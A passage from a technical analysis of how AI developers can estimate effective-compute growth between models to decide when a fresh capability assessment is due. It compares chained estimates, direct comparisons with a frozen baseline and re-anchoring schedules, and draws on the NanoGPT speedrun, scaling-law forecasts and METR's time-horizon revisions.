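| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, one of them shared | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The first layout is slightly worse than the alternating layout in operations and much worse in time. It performs about 22 per cent fewer useful operations per second on Microsoft's hardware and software. The second layout is 3 per cent better in operations but clearly worse in time. Microsoft kept the alternating layout.

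Microsoft mostly compares architectures by operations because engineers have spent years speeding up established ones, and it thinks a new one should be judged as if it had received equal effort. That suits a chain of effective compute, which is measured in operations. But developers sometimes adopt a change for its speed, which can introduce errors into the chain. If a team replaced the shared-expert layout with the alternating one, the change would be worth 1.22x by time but 0.97x by operations. A chain that multiplies whichever figure justified each decision would record a 22 per cent gain when effective compute had fallen by 3 per cent.

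Faster training raises effective compute by letting the developer do more operations in the same number of weeks. The ratio of training compute already includes those operations, so adding the time saving to the recipe's part of the link would count it twice.

### A public chain: the NanoGPT speedrun

Companies don't publish their lists of accepted changes, but the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition, does. Contributors train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 nats on a fixed set of web text, and the fastest time is the record. Each record normally builds on the code of the one before. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average gain per record was under 5 per cent. METR warns that the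 list of records includes only the ideas that worked.

The speedrun avoids the worst of the selection problem because it doesn't multiply ratios. Every record is a time to the same target, so the total speedup is the first time divided by the last, and luck in the intermediate records doesn't affect it. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, re-ran the human records available by May 2025 on their own cluster and reported reproducing them almost exactly.

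According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the competition's public code repository, record 21 first stood at 2.933 minutes. The organisers then banned a slow compiler option and began timing ten previously untimed steps. Under the new rules the same record took 2.997 minutes, and with a newer version of PyTorch it took 3.014. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, was slower than the original time for record 21 but 0.8 per cent faster than the latest one. By October 2025 record 41 stood at 2.345 minutes, which is a 19.2x speedup over the starting time of 45 minutes. Multiplying the speedup up to record 21, based on its original time, by the speedup from record 21 to record 41, based on its latest time, gives 19.7x. The two totals differ by less than 3 per cent, and the second can be calculated only because the organisers re-timed record 21.

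While re-timing record 21, the maintainer, Keller Jordan, changed some constants in the number format of the output layer, expecting a small improvement. The next four records changed only how the code ran, so the rules did not require proof that they still met the target loss of 3.28. The holder of record 24 later ran the statistics and found that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, had reached only 3.281. Jordan attributed the misses to his own change and let the records stand.

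An error of 0.001 nats is equivalent to about 0.6 per cent of the training, based on a later version of the code in which cutting 30 of 1,440 training steps raised the loss by 0.0038 nats. Records 22, 23 and 24 claimed gains of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 per cent. Four links in a row had therefore inherited an error that none of them introduced and that was about as large as the gains being reported. Record 26 brought the loss back under the target, after which the earlier error no longer affected the total.

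Small measured gains also depend on the machine. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a blog post about a record set by three Yale classmates, reports that essentially the same previous-record code took 80.4, about 81.8 and 85.9 seconds on three systems. When the students timed the old and new code side by side, the new code was 0.55 seconds faster on one machine and 0.69 seconds faster on another, a gain of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent. Comparing the old code on the slowest system with the new code on the fastest would have given an apparent gain of 7.6 per cent.

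The students had tried a couple of dozen ideas, and most made things worse. They ran each idea once, dropped about a third of them, and gave the rest eight runs. Ten runs of the previous record's code on their main machine had an average loss of 3.2794. That is below the target, but a t-test on those runs gives a p-value of about 0.12, and new submissions need less than 0.01. Different hardware may explain this, and so may selection. Contributors shorten the training until the loss only just passes, and some of them will have passed with lucky runs.

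In a chain of this kind, parts that have no effect can go unnoticed for a long time. METR notes that the compiled code had ignored the window size setting for months before an AI agent noticed. Each new record only had to beat the current code, and contributors did not need to check that every earlier part still had an effect.

*Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), on models for database tables, reports an 8.11-fold cumulative speedup but calls its entries "chronological records, not controlled comparisons". To credit gains to particular changes, the team ran a separate sweep with matched settings and several seeds. The 8.11-fold figure also depends on when the runs were checked. The record run had reached the target by its first scheduled check, which took up 60 per cent of the measured time, so neither its time nor the reference time shows exactly when the model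 reached the target.

The choice of unit matters less in the speedrun than in Microsoft's example. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used AI coding tools to estimate the operations behind each record, and found that only about 1.1x of the total speedup came from anything other than reducing the number of operations. The starting code was already well optimised, so there was little else to gain. Over a longer period the choice of unit and method matters more. METR cites two estimates of progress since the original GPT-2 of 2019: 707x in time on fixed hardware and about 75x in cost.

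The closest public equivalent to a bundled validation run is the competition's second track, which uses a model of 350 million parameters instead of 124 million and a lower target loss. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the small track's accumulated changes and ran them on this track. They had cut training time on the small model from 45 minutes to 2.992 minutes, a 15.0x gain. On the larger model they cut it from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, an 11.9x gain, so the multiple was about a fifth smaller. An earlier version of the code, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the GPT-2 of that size on a common-sense benchmark at 2.5 times lower cost than the baseline. On the small model, that version had been about 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline.

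These comparisons differ in tuning, target and price as well as scale, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. Gundlach suspects that contributors have over-optimised for the small benchmark, using tricks such as learning-rate adjustments that work at only one size. He finds no strong dependence on scale in the other changes.

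## Is a direct comparison with the last assessed model more accurate?

A direct comparison is usually more accurate for a fourfold trigger because it is a single estimate, so errors can't build up across links. However, it has to cover more of the old recipe's curve than a single link would, and the developer has to keep the old recipe usable. The gap between plausible curves is small over fourfold or fivefold growth, but over fiftyfold growth it can exceed the error of a mediocre chain of estimates.

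### Freezing the baseline

The procedure starts when the developer assesses M0. Staff archive everything they would need to train a model of another size with M0's recipe: the code, the tokenizer, the training text, and the rules for choosing the learning rate and other settings at each size. They also keep the ladder of smaller models, M0 itself, and the held-out text used to score all of these models. None of this changes until the next full assessment.

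When a new model is ready, staff measure its loss on the frozen text and use the frozen curve to convert that loss into a multiple of M0's compute.

A direct comparison still has errors from the two loss readings and the curve, the same errors as a chain whose links share their readings and one curve. It is more accurate than the chains developers are likely to build in practice, where teams score the intermediate models again, refit the curve, or multiply accepted gains that were inflated by luck. It also always gives the answer in the same unit, compute spent on M0's recipe.

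A yes-or-no version of the test needs no fitted curve. The developer trains the frozen recipe once more, with four times M0's compute. If the new model has a lower loss than this comparison model, it is past 4x, give or take a few per cent for noise in the readings. However, the extra run can take more compute than training the new model did. Suppose the new model used 2.5 times M0's compute and its recipe is twice as efficient, so the true multiple is 5x. The extra run would use 1.6 times as much compute as the new model did, and it would produce a worse model. Most developers would extrapolate the curve instead.

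### When one estimate beats several

Let σ_D be the standard deviation of the direct comparison's log error, including the uncertainty in the curve. A chain of n independent, unbiased links, each with standard deviation σ, has a total of σ√n. The direct comparison is more accurate when

σ_D < σ√n, or equivalently n > (σ_D / σ)²

If the estimates are also biased, by b_D in the direct comparison and by b in every link, the condition becomes

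σ_D² + b_D² < nσ² + n²b²

In the five-link example, the chain's total log error was 0.447. Suppose the direct comparison has a log error of 0.3, which is 1.5 times the error of one link because the two models are further apart. At a true multiple of 5x, the developer's chance of missing the assessment falls from 31 to 23 per cent. At 6x it falls from 18 to 9 per cent. At 3x, where no assessment is due, the chance of a false alarm falls from 26 to 17 per cent. The more accurate estimate therefore reduces both kinds of error, while lowering the trigger would reduce misses but add false alarms.

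The error of 0.3 for a direct comparison is only an illustration, and the break-even point depends heavily on how accurate the links are. If each link has an error of 0.2, the direct comparison is more accurate from the third link on. If each link has an error of 0.1, it is more accurate only from the tenth, or from the fifth if each link is also 5 per cent too low. If the links were unbiased and had an error as small as the seed noise on the RoPE ladder, the chain would need more than two hundred links before the direct comparison became more accurate. A developer with very precise links could therefore keep chaining, but it would have to know that they were unbiased.

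### A longer reach past the ladder

The direct comparison's main weakness is that it relies on extrapolating the curve beyond the largest model trained with the frozen recipe. Karypis and colleagues found that they could barely distinguish between values of the irreducible loss using their ladder. The table extends three of their RoPE fits beyond a model at the top of the ladder with a loss of 2.317 nats, assuming that each curve passes through that model.

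| Loss of the new model (nats) | Multiple if E = 0.3 | Multiple at the best fit, E = 0.641 | Multiple if E = 1.0 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.182 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 2.098 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 2.002 | 30 | 38 | 53 | 1.8 |
| 1.930 | 71 | 97 | 155 | 2.2 |

A developer that assesses at every fourfold increase stays near the top row, but one that has gone a long time without a full assessment could end up at the bottom, where the same loss gives an estimate of 71x or 155x.

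On a log scale, the gap between the outer curves grows slightly faster than the distance covered, while a chain's random error grows more slowly. Over a long enough distance, a chain whose baselines keep pace with the models therefore becomes more accurate than the direct comparison. In the earlier example, where each link is a 1.38x step with an error of 0.2, this happens after about twelve links, when the newest model has nearly fifty times the effective compute of M0. This calculation favors the chain, because it counts the whole gap between the two curves as the direct comparison's error and ignores any bias in the links.

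M0 should be one of the points on the curve. Reflection's ladder stopped at about one-fifteenth of its target model's compute. If a developer fitted only such a ladder and left M0 out, both M0 and the new model would lie beyond the last point. The two outer RoPE curves would then give 5.0x and 7.3x for the same pair of models, compared with 5.0x and 6.2x if both curves passed through M0. M0 belongs on the curve only if its recipe matches the ladder's. It may not match if a company trains its main model on many more tokens per parameter than its test models.

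### How far scaling laws have reached

The nearest published test of such an extrapolation is Delphi, a suite of language models released in May 2026 by Will Held and the Marin community, an open model-building project. One recipe turns any compute budget into a model configuration, and the team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models. According to Marin's information page for one of the models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered its forecast for the largest run in advance. That run used 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the compute behind the forecast, and its final loss came within 0.2 per cent of the prediction. For a loss of about 2 nats, the difference is 0.004 nats, which that far out on the best-fitting RoPE curve would be an error of only 6 per cent in compute.

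The small error on the largest run may have been luck. *Meta Models* (2026) gives the mean error of the team's forecast over all seven held-out runs, at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, as 0.0182 nats. That is several times the error on the largest run, though the two figures may not refer to loss on the same text. On the RoPE curve, it would correspond to a log error in compute of 0.20 to 0.26, depending on the distance. A standard Chinchilla-type law fitted to the 81 smaller runs missed the same seven by 0.149 nats on average, which would make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of five or more. The choice of how to fit the same ladder therefore mattered more than any other source of error considered so far, apart from the measure of performance.

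*Meta Models* also shows how error grows with distance. Its own method, which corrects a fitted law with a neural network designed for small tables of data, had errors of 0.005 nats at about 3 times the largest fitted compute, 0.006 at 33 times and 0.032 at 333 times. On the RoPE curve these would be log errors of roughly 0.06, 0.08 and 0.46. The smallest is the relevant one for a fourfold trigger, and it suggests that 0.3 is pessimistic when the recipe scales predictably and the ladder is dense. But Delphi's recipe was built to scale predictably, and an old commercial recipe may not have been.

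Other forecasts have also succeeded. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that, for a model of particle-physics data, a law fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP predicted the losses of five larger runs to within 0.66 per cent. The largest used 113 times as much compute. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code with high accuracy from models trained the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute, but it gave no figure. Teams are more likely to publish forecasts that worked, so this record probably makes the method look more accurate than it is.

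The choice of formula can also make a forecast badly wrong. On Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the largest model. Adding a floor cut the error on held-out models from about 22 per cent to 6 per cent on one version of the training data and 10 per cent on another. If a frozen curve predicts too low a loss at large scale, the old recipe looks better than it is, so the new model's multiple comes out too small and the developer assesses too late.

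Even with the right formula, the data may not determine the answer. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard five-parameter law to four published ladders. For each ladder, they then searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as that fit but gave the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. These curves differed by 14x to 146x in the compute needed to reach a target loss. Part of the spread arose because the standard search had stopped short of the best fit. But in a synthetic case, they proved that two fits were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fitting error, and those still differed by 74.6x.

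These are worst cases because the search is designed to find extremes. One of the four ladders is credited to Held and colleagues and is probably Delphi's. If so, its successful forecast shows that the team chose a good curve, but the ladder alone would not have ruled out the bad ones. A developer who relies on a frozen curve can report the full range of multiples from curves that fit about equally well. If 4x lies inside that range, the comparison can't establish whether the multiple is above or below 4x.

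### When no amount of compute is enough

The frozen curve flattens towards its floor, E, so the multiple grows without limit as the new model's loss approaches E. On the invented baseline from the first section, with a floor of 1.60 nats and M0 at 2.00, a new model at 1.70 nats gets a multiple of about 10,000x and one at 1.65 gets about a million. At 1.59 the formula takes a fractional power of a negative number, so no finite multiple exists. According to the fitted curve, M0's recipe would not reach that loss at any scale.

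This can happen because the loss floor depends on the training recipe as well as the text. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied training on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute, and compared recipes by the limit that each one's fitted loss curve approaches. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models gave a significantly lower limit than a single well-tuned model. If M0 were a single model and its successor averaged many models trained on the same text, the successor's loss could fall below any loss that M0's recipe could reach.

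An infinite multiple is above 4x, so the assessment is due. It doesn't show how far the model has advanced, and a developer who wants a number would have to switch to a newer baseline. On the invented curve the 4x point is at 1.925 nats, far above the floor, so a model would have to improve enormously in one step to skip every finite reading. A reading below the floor should therefore prompt a check for simpler explanations. The fitted floor may be too high, or the new model may have partly memorised the frozen test text because it leaked into the training data.

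A frozen corpus can raise the floor by itself. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, running M0's recipe with five times the compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text as M0 used. Once the archive runs out, the extra compute goes into repeating old text, which helps less, and the curve flattens early. So the developer has to archive more text than M0 used.

Some of the archive may also become unusable. A data licence can expire, old code may not run on new chips, and a test that seemed hard in one year may be saturated two years later. If the training text is gone but the ladder's trained models survive, staff can still score all of them on a new test and fit a new curve, but they can't add larger models to the ladder. A change of tokenizer is easier to handle. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, compared models with different tokenizers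 by combining the probabilities of word pieces into one probability for each whole word.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Even an exact effective-compute multiple based on pretraining loss can miss much of what a new model can do. In the same paper, Hu and colleagues tested formulas that predict a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its average loss. The formulas' errors were around four times as large on models with a different architecture and training corpus as on fresh runs of the setup they were fitted to, although the formulas used each model's true loss. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ in ability, especially when their recipes are as different as those of M0 and a distant successor.

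Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and is adjusted towards the attempts that earn a reward. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* is the 25-billion-parameter Delphi model after such training on hard competition mathematics, during which its reward rose from about 4 to about 29 per cent. This is a score on the training problems, so it may overstate the general gain. Both versions share the same pretrained model, so comparing their pretraining losses gives exactly 1x. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture gains from longer reasoning, which uses more computation when the model answers. A chain of pretraining losses misses both gains too, so this is no reason to prefer chaining. Anthropic's rule accounted for these gains by elapsed time.

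A developer could instead freeze a set of tasks and place the new model on M0's curve for those tasks. This accounts for reasoning and reinforcement learning, provided that staff settle which of those techniques the old ladder models also get, but the curve is much harder to extrapolate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on the Pythia models in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They scored the models on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, fitted a law to those trained with less compute, and predicted the result for the one trained with the most, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. They repeated this with larger and larger models in the fit. Forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute, or about 1/30 when each model had 10,000 attempts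 per problem.

"Reliable" here refers to the score. With one or 100 attempts, the error settled at about 10 per cent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a single attempt the fitted exponent was 0.121, so by the same reasoning as for loss, a 10 per cent error in that quantity corresponds to a log error in compute of at least 0.1/0.121, or 0.83. This is a factor of 2.3, a much larger error than that of a chain of five mediocre links. The curve is steeper with more attempts. At the largest number of attempts the exponent was 0.375, so fourfold compute removes about 40 per cent of the reducible part of the score, compared with 15 per cent for a single attempt. The multiple for the same pair of models could therefore differ depending on how many attempts staff allowed.

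When small models all score near zero on a hard test, their scores give no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues found that the Delphi models stayed near zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOP, while the 10^23 FLOP model solved 25.9 per cent of the problems. A standard scaling law fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP predicted a score 13 percentage points too low for that model. Including models of up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of its compute, only reduced the error to 12 points. The same error in extrapolating a frozen baseline would make the old recipe look weaker than it is and the new model's multiple too large.

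Van Adrichem and colleagues fixed much of this by showing the models part of a worked solution, or letting a stronger model influence their choice of words, so that even the small ones scored above zero. They then fitted one law to both scale and amount of help, and used it to predict scores without help. When a stronger model provided the help, a fit using only models of up to 10^20 FLOP gave a forecast within 3 points. A developer could use the same method to extend a frozen ladder on a dangerous-capability test that its small models fail completely. It would also have to write and archive the worked solutions, and for some of those tests a worked solution is dangerous information.

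## Does periodic re-anchoring to a fixed reference model limit drift?

Re-anchoring means replacing or correcting a chained estimate with a fresh comparison against a fixed reference model. It limits drift because each fresh comparison discards the errors of the links before it, so the total error no longer grows with the length of the chain. The error of the fresh comparison remains, and it grows as the reference ages. With links as noisy as those in the running example, a developer would re-anchor to the last assessed model about every third model.

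### Three designs and their errors

A developer can avoid chaining by comparing every new model with one reference. It can also chain from model to model but compare with the reference again every k models. A third option is to make several overlapping comparisons, for example between each model and the two before it, and fit them jointly.

As before, σ is the standard deviation of one link's log error. Write σ_A for the standard deviation of a comparison with the reference, and suppose for now that all errors are independent. If the developer compares every model with the reference, the variance of each estimate is σ_A², however many models it has trained. If it chains and returns every k models, the variance is

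σ_A² + rσ²

where r is the number of links since the last return. Since r goes from 0 to k − 1 and then back to 0, the variance never exceeds σ_A² + (k − 1)σ². If the comparison with the reference takes so long that the developer has to decide without it, the limit is k links instead of k − 1.

Re-anchoring also limits how far a repeated bias accumulates. If every link is 5 per cent too low, a ten-link chain gives 0.60 of the true total. If every third model is compared directly with the reference model, at most two biased links remain, and the estimate is at worst 0.90 of the true total, apart from any bias in the anchor comparison.

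The table gives the standard deviation of the log error for σ = 0.2 and σ_A = 0.3, with M0 as the reference.

| Newest model | Chain only | Direct comparison every time | Chain, returning every third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| M2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| M3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| M5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| M8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| M12 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Re-anchoring before M3 would replace a good estimate with a slightly worse one. The figure of 0.3 also can't be right for every row, because M1 is only 1.38 times M0, while M12 is nearly fifty times M0, and at that ratio the outer RoPE curves differ by a factor of about 1.8.

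The overlapping design needs a fit. Let x_i be the log effective compute of model Mi, with x_0 = 0. Each comparison between Mi and Mj gives a measured value y_ij for the difference x_j − x_i, with variance σ_ij². The developer chooses the x values that minimise

Σ (y_ij − (x_j − x_i))² / σ_ij²

over all the comparisons, much as price statisticians do when they compare many countries at once. The variance of the fitted multiple between two models has a convenient physical equivalent. Replace each comparison with an electrical resistor whose resistance is the comparison's variance, and the variance of the fitted multiple is the resistance between the two models. Links in a chain add up like resistors in series, and independent routes combine like resistors in parallel.

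Suppose the developer compares each model with its two immediate predecessors, and every comparison has an error of 0.2. There are then nine comparisons between M0 and M5 instead of five, and fitting them together reduces the error of the total from 0.45 to 0.23. Over long chains, the error still grows with the square root of the number of models, but about 2.2 times more slowly. This improvement requires the nine errors to be independent. If staff read each model's loss once and convert all the readings with one curve, the extra comparisons add no information, and the fit gives the same answer as the original five-comparison chain.

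### An old reference

A developer might measure every model against one older model, R, for years instead of using the last assessed model, M0, as the reference. The trigger depends on growth since M0, so the developer would have to divide the newest model's multiple over R by M0's multiple over R. If the two comparisons have independent errors of 0.3, the quotient has an error of 0.42, almost as large as that of the five-link chain.

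Some of the error cancels if both comparisons use the same curve, but the remaining error is larger for an older reference. For example, a step may look like 3.0x on the RoPE curve with an irreducible loss of 0.3. On the curve with an irreducible loss of 1.0, the same step is 3.4x if it starts from a model at the top of the ladder, and 3.8x if it starts from a model with ten times as much effective compute.

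Using the last assessed model as the reference avoids both problems. The multiple returns to 1 at every assessment, so the developer doesn't have to estimate a multiple much above 4x unless it misses an assessment.

### Combining the chain with the direct estimate

A developer who has both a chain and a direct comparison doesn't have to throw one away. If the two are unbiased, independent and measure the same quantity, the best combination is an average of their logarithms, weighted by the inverse of each variance. For M5 in the running example, the chain has a variance of 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 and the direct comparison 0.3² = 0.09. The weights come to 31 per cent for the chain and 69 per cent for the direct comparison, and

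combined variance = 1 / (1/0.20 + 1/0.09) = 0.062

so the standard deviation is about 0.25. At a true multiple of 5x, the developer would miss the assessment 19 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the direct comparison alone and 31 per cent for the chain. At 6x the miss rate is 5 per cent, and at 3x the rate of false alarms is 12 per cent.

The gain from averaging the two estimates shrinks quickly when their errors are correlated. Both estimates end at M5, so they may well use the same loss measurement for it. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted average has an error of 0.294, barely better than the direct comparison's 0.3.

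A biased chain can make the weighted average worse than the direct comparison for deciding when to run the assessment. If every link is 5 per cent too low, the average is typically 4.6x when the true value is 5x, and the developer misses the assessment 28 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent with the direct comparison alone. The average still has the smaller root-mean-square error, 0.26 against 0.30, but it underestimates more often, which delays the assessment.

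### The loop check

The chain and the direct comparison each give an estimate of M5 relative to M0. If the only error is random, the two estimates should agree within their combined noise. The log gap between them has a variance of 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29, so its standard deviation is 0.54. The estimates should therefore differ by less than a factor of 1.7 about two-thirds of the time. They should differ by more than a factor of 3 (a log gap of about 1.1) only about 4 per cent of the time, so a gap that large suggests bias or path dependence.

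This check is coarse. A 5 per cent downward bias in all five links moves the gap by 0.26, which raises the chance of a gap above 1.1 only from about 4 per cent to about 6. In the earlier noise-free example, path dependence produced a gap of 0.28 (21.1x from the chain and 27.9x from the direct comparison), which would be just as hard to detect. Averaging the signed gaps over successive loops helps, but at this noise level it takes about eighteen loops for a bias of 5 per cent per link to move the average two standard deviations from zero. With errors of 0.05 per link and 0.1 for the direct comparison, the gap would have a standard deviation of 0.15, and one loop would nearly be enough to detect a discrepancy of 0.28.

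Comparing the chained estimate with the direct one can only reveal errors that affect the two differently, so agreement between them doesn't prove that either is accurate. An error they share, such as a wrong value for the irreducible loss, drops out of the gap between them. If staff use one curve and one reading per model for both estimates, the middle models cancel and the gap is exactly zero, even if the curve is badly wrong.

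### When the two estimates disagree

Suppose the chain gives 2.5x and the direct comparison gives 8x. The natural-log gap is 1.16, just past the warning level. The weighted average is 5.6x, and the formula still gives it an error of 0.25, because the combined variance depends only on the assumed errors and not on how far apart the estimates are. The developer would report 5.6x, which neither method produced, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 3.4x to 9.1x.

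If the chained estimate is biased, averaging it with the direct estimate moves a sound estimate towards a biased one. If path dependence explains the gap between them, both estimates may be exact but in different units, and their average is not a ratio of compute under any recipe. In that case, the developer has to report whichever quantity its policy specifies.

To narrow down the cause of the gap, staff can first rescore the archived M0 with the current software on the frozen text. M0 hasn't changed, so a different score means the test has. If the score is the same, they can recompute the whole chain with M0's curve throughout. If the gap disappears, it came from changing baselines. If it remains, the likely cause is a fault in particular readings or in the conversion of compute. Comparing M0 directly with a model halfway along the chain then shows which half contains the fault, as long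 as the fault is much larger than the error of that comparison. Until staff find the cause, it is safer to act on the higher estimate, which here means doing an assessment even though the alarm may be false.

### Choosing k and replacing the reference

The value of k follows from the largest error the developer will accept. Rearranging the limit gives

k = 1 + (σ_max² − σ_A²) / σ²

rounded down. To stay within 0.45, about the error of the five-link chain, the example's developer can set k at 3. With links of 0.1 it could go up to 12, and if those links were also 5 per cent too low, only to 5. No choice of k brings the limit below σ_A, so a developer who needs better than 0.3 has to improve the anchor comparison or combine it with the chain.

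A fixed schedule includes some comparisons that can't change the decision. The developer could instead compare directly with M0 as soon as the running estimate comes within two standard deviations of the trigger. After n links, that happens when the estimate exceeds 4 · e^(−2σ√n), which with σ = 0.2 is 2.3x after two links and 2.0x after three. In the example, the typical estimates are 1.9x at M2 and 2.6x at M3, so the developer would normally make the direct comparison at M3. If it combines the direct and chained estimates, the error is 0.23 at M3 and 0.36 at M5, compared with 0.41 at M5 if it discards the chained estimate.

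Every full assessment supplies a new reference, which is enough for the trigger. A company that also wants a record of growth over several years has to connect these references, and the connections form a chain of their own. Over fifteen of the example's models, which multiply effective compute about 125-fold, replacing the reference every five models leaves three connections. If each has an error of 0.3, the total error is 0.52, compared with 0.77 for the plain chain of fifteen links. If M0 remained the only reference, the newest model would fall where the outer RoPE curves differ by about 0.8 in logarithms, although that is a range between extremes and not a standard deviation.

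The developer should replace a reference model while it can still score models against both the old reference and the new one. If the old reference runs only on a vendor's servers, the vendor may suddenly retire it, making this comparison impossible.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR has publicly made such a replacement, though its estimates are in hours, not compute. It estimates a model's time horizon, the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR moved from its original estimates (Time Horizon 1) to Time Horizon 1.1, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and changing the software that runs the tests (METR, 2026). It published old and new horizons for seven models.

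| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new tasks, the horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell and those of the five later models rose. A change of scale alone would have moved every horizon by the same percentage and left the ratios between models unchanged. From GPT-4 0314 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones.

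Switching tasks partway through a record also changes the estimated growth. Using the old tasks up to the switch and the new ones after it gives 55x if the switch is at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46x at o3, and 38x at GPT-5. Linking the two scales by an average of all seven models would not help, because some models' estimates rise on the new tasks and others fall, and the changes nearly cancel. The average correction is a factor of 0.96, which would make the tests appear to agree even though they differ by more than half on some models.

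METR re-estimated, on the new version, 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. It left out some because they were no longer publicly available, needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, or had been far from the frontier when released. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it carried the old values over into the new series. With these included, the horizon doubles every 196 days on both versions. This hides a change among models since 2023, where METR has data from both versions: the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises growth from 4.6x to 6.9x a year.

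METR attributes the new figures mainly to the different tasks and to random noise during a run, with a smaller part due to the software. To separate the causes, it ran some models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, it was 116 and 119. The effect of changing the software therefore depended on the tasks. Multiplying the separate effects of changing the software and changing the tasks predicts a horizon of 96 minutes when both change, but METR measured 119. Part of that difference is noise, but METR found that o3 scored significantly higher with the old software on the old tasks.

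The replacement made estimates at the top of the range more precise. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest.

### Correcting every model at once

About five weeks later METR changed its figures again, this time without running new tests. METR (2026) had been fitting each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length with an S-shaped curve, defined by the horizon and a slope. A penalty on steep slopes made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, which succeed at most of the available tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task, so their horizons came out too long, while those of weak models came out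 too short. The mistake therefore exaggerated growth. Correcting it on 3 March cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Aigazine reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours before the correction, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected figure was 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Dividing the corrected figure by Claude Opus 4.5's January value of 320 minutes gives 2.2x, while dividing the two uncorrected figures gives 2.7x. The correction could have cut Opus 4.5's horizon by up to 20 per cent, so the like-for-like ratio may be as high as 2.8x. Correcting only the newest model in a chain can therefore give a less accurate ratio than correcting none.

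METR could repair the whole series because it had kept the result of every attempt and could refit every model with the same code. A developer needs the same kind of archive. If it records only the multiples, a mistake in the curve from two years ago stays in the product permanently. Raw readings are also more useful to outsiders. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of its pretraining improved over time and proposed the series as a measure for pacing development. If all the figures refer to one text and one tokenizer, anyone with a baseline curve can compare any two of those models without chaining estimates.

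Refitting removes an error shared by all the models, but some errors affect only one. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributed the drop to a handful of optimisation tasks at which the model does especially well. A large shared error can also have little effect on growth rates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis.

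Even the improved set of tasks has aged. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D-relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

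### Frozen items that expose a moving judge

Re-anchoring works only if every comparison with the reference is judged by the same standard. When people or other models do the grading, their standards can drift too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models whose versions never changed.

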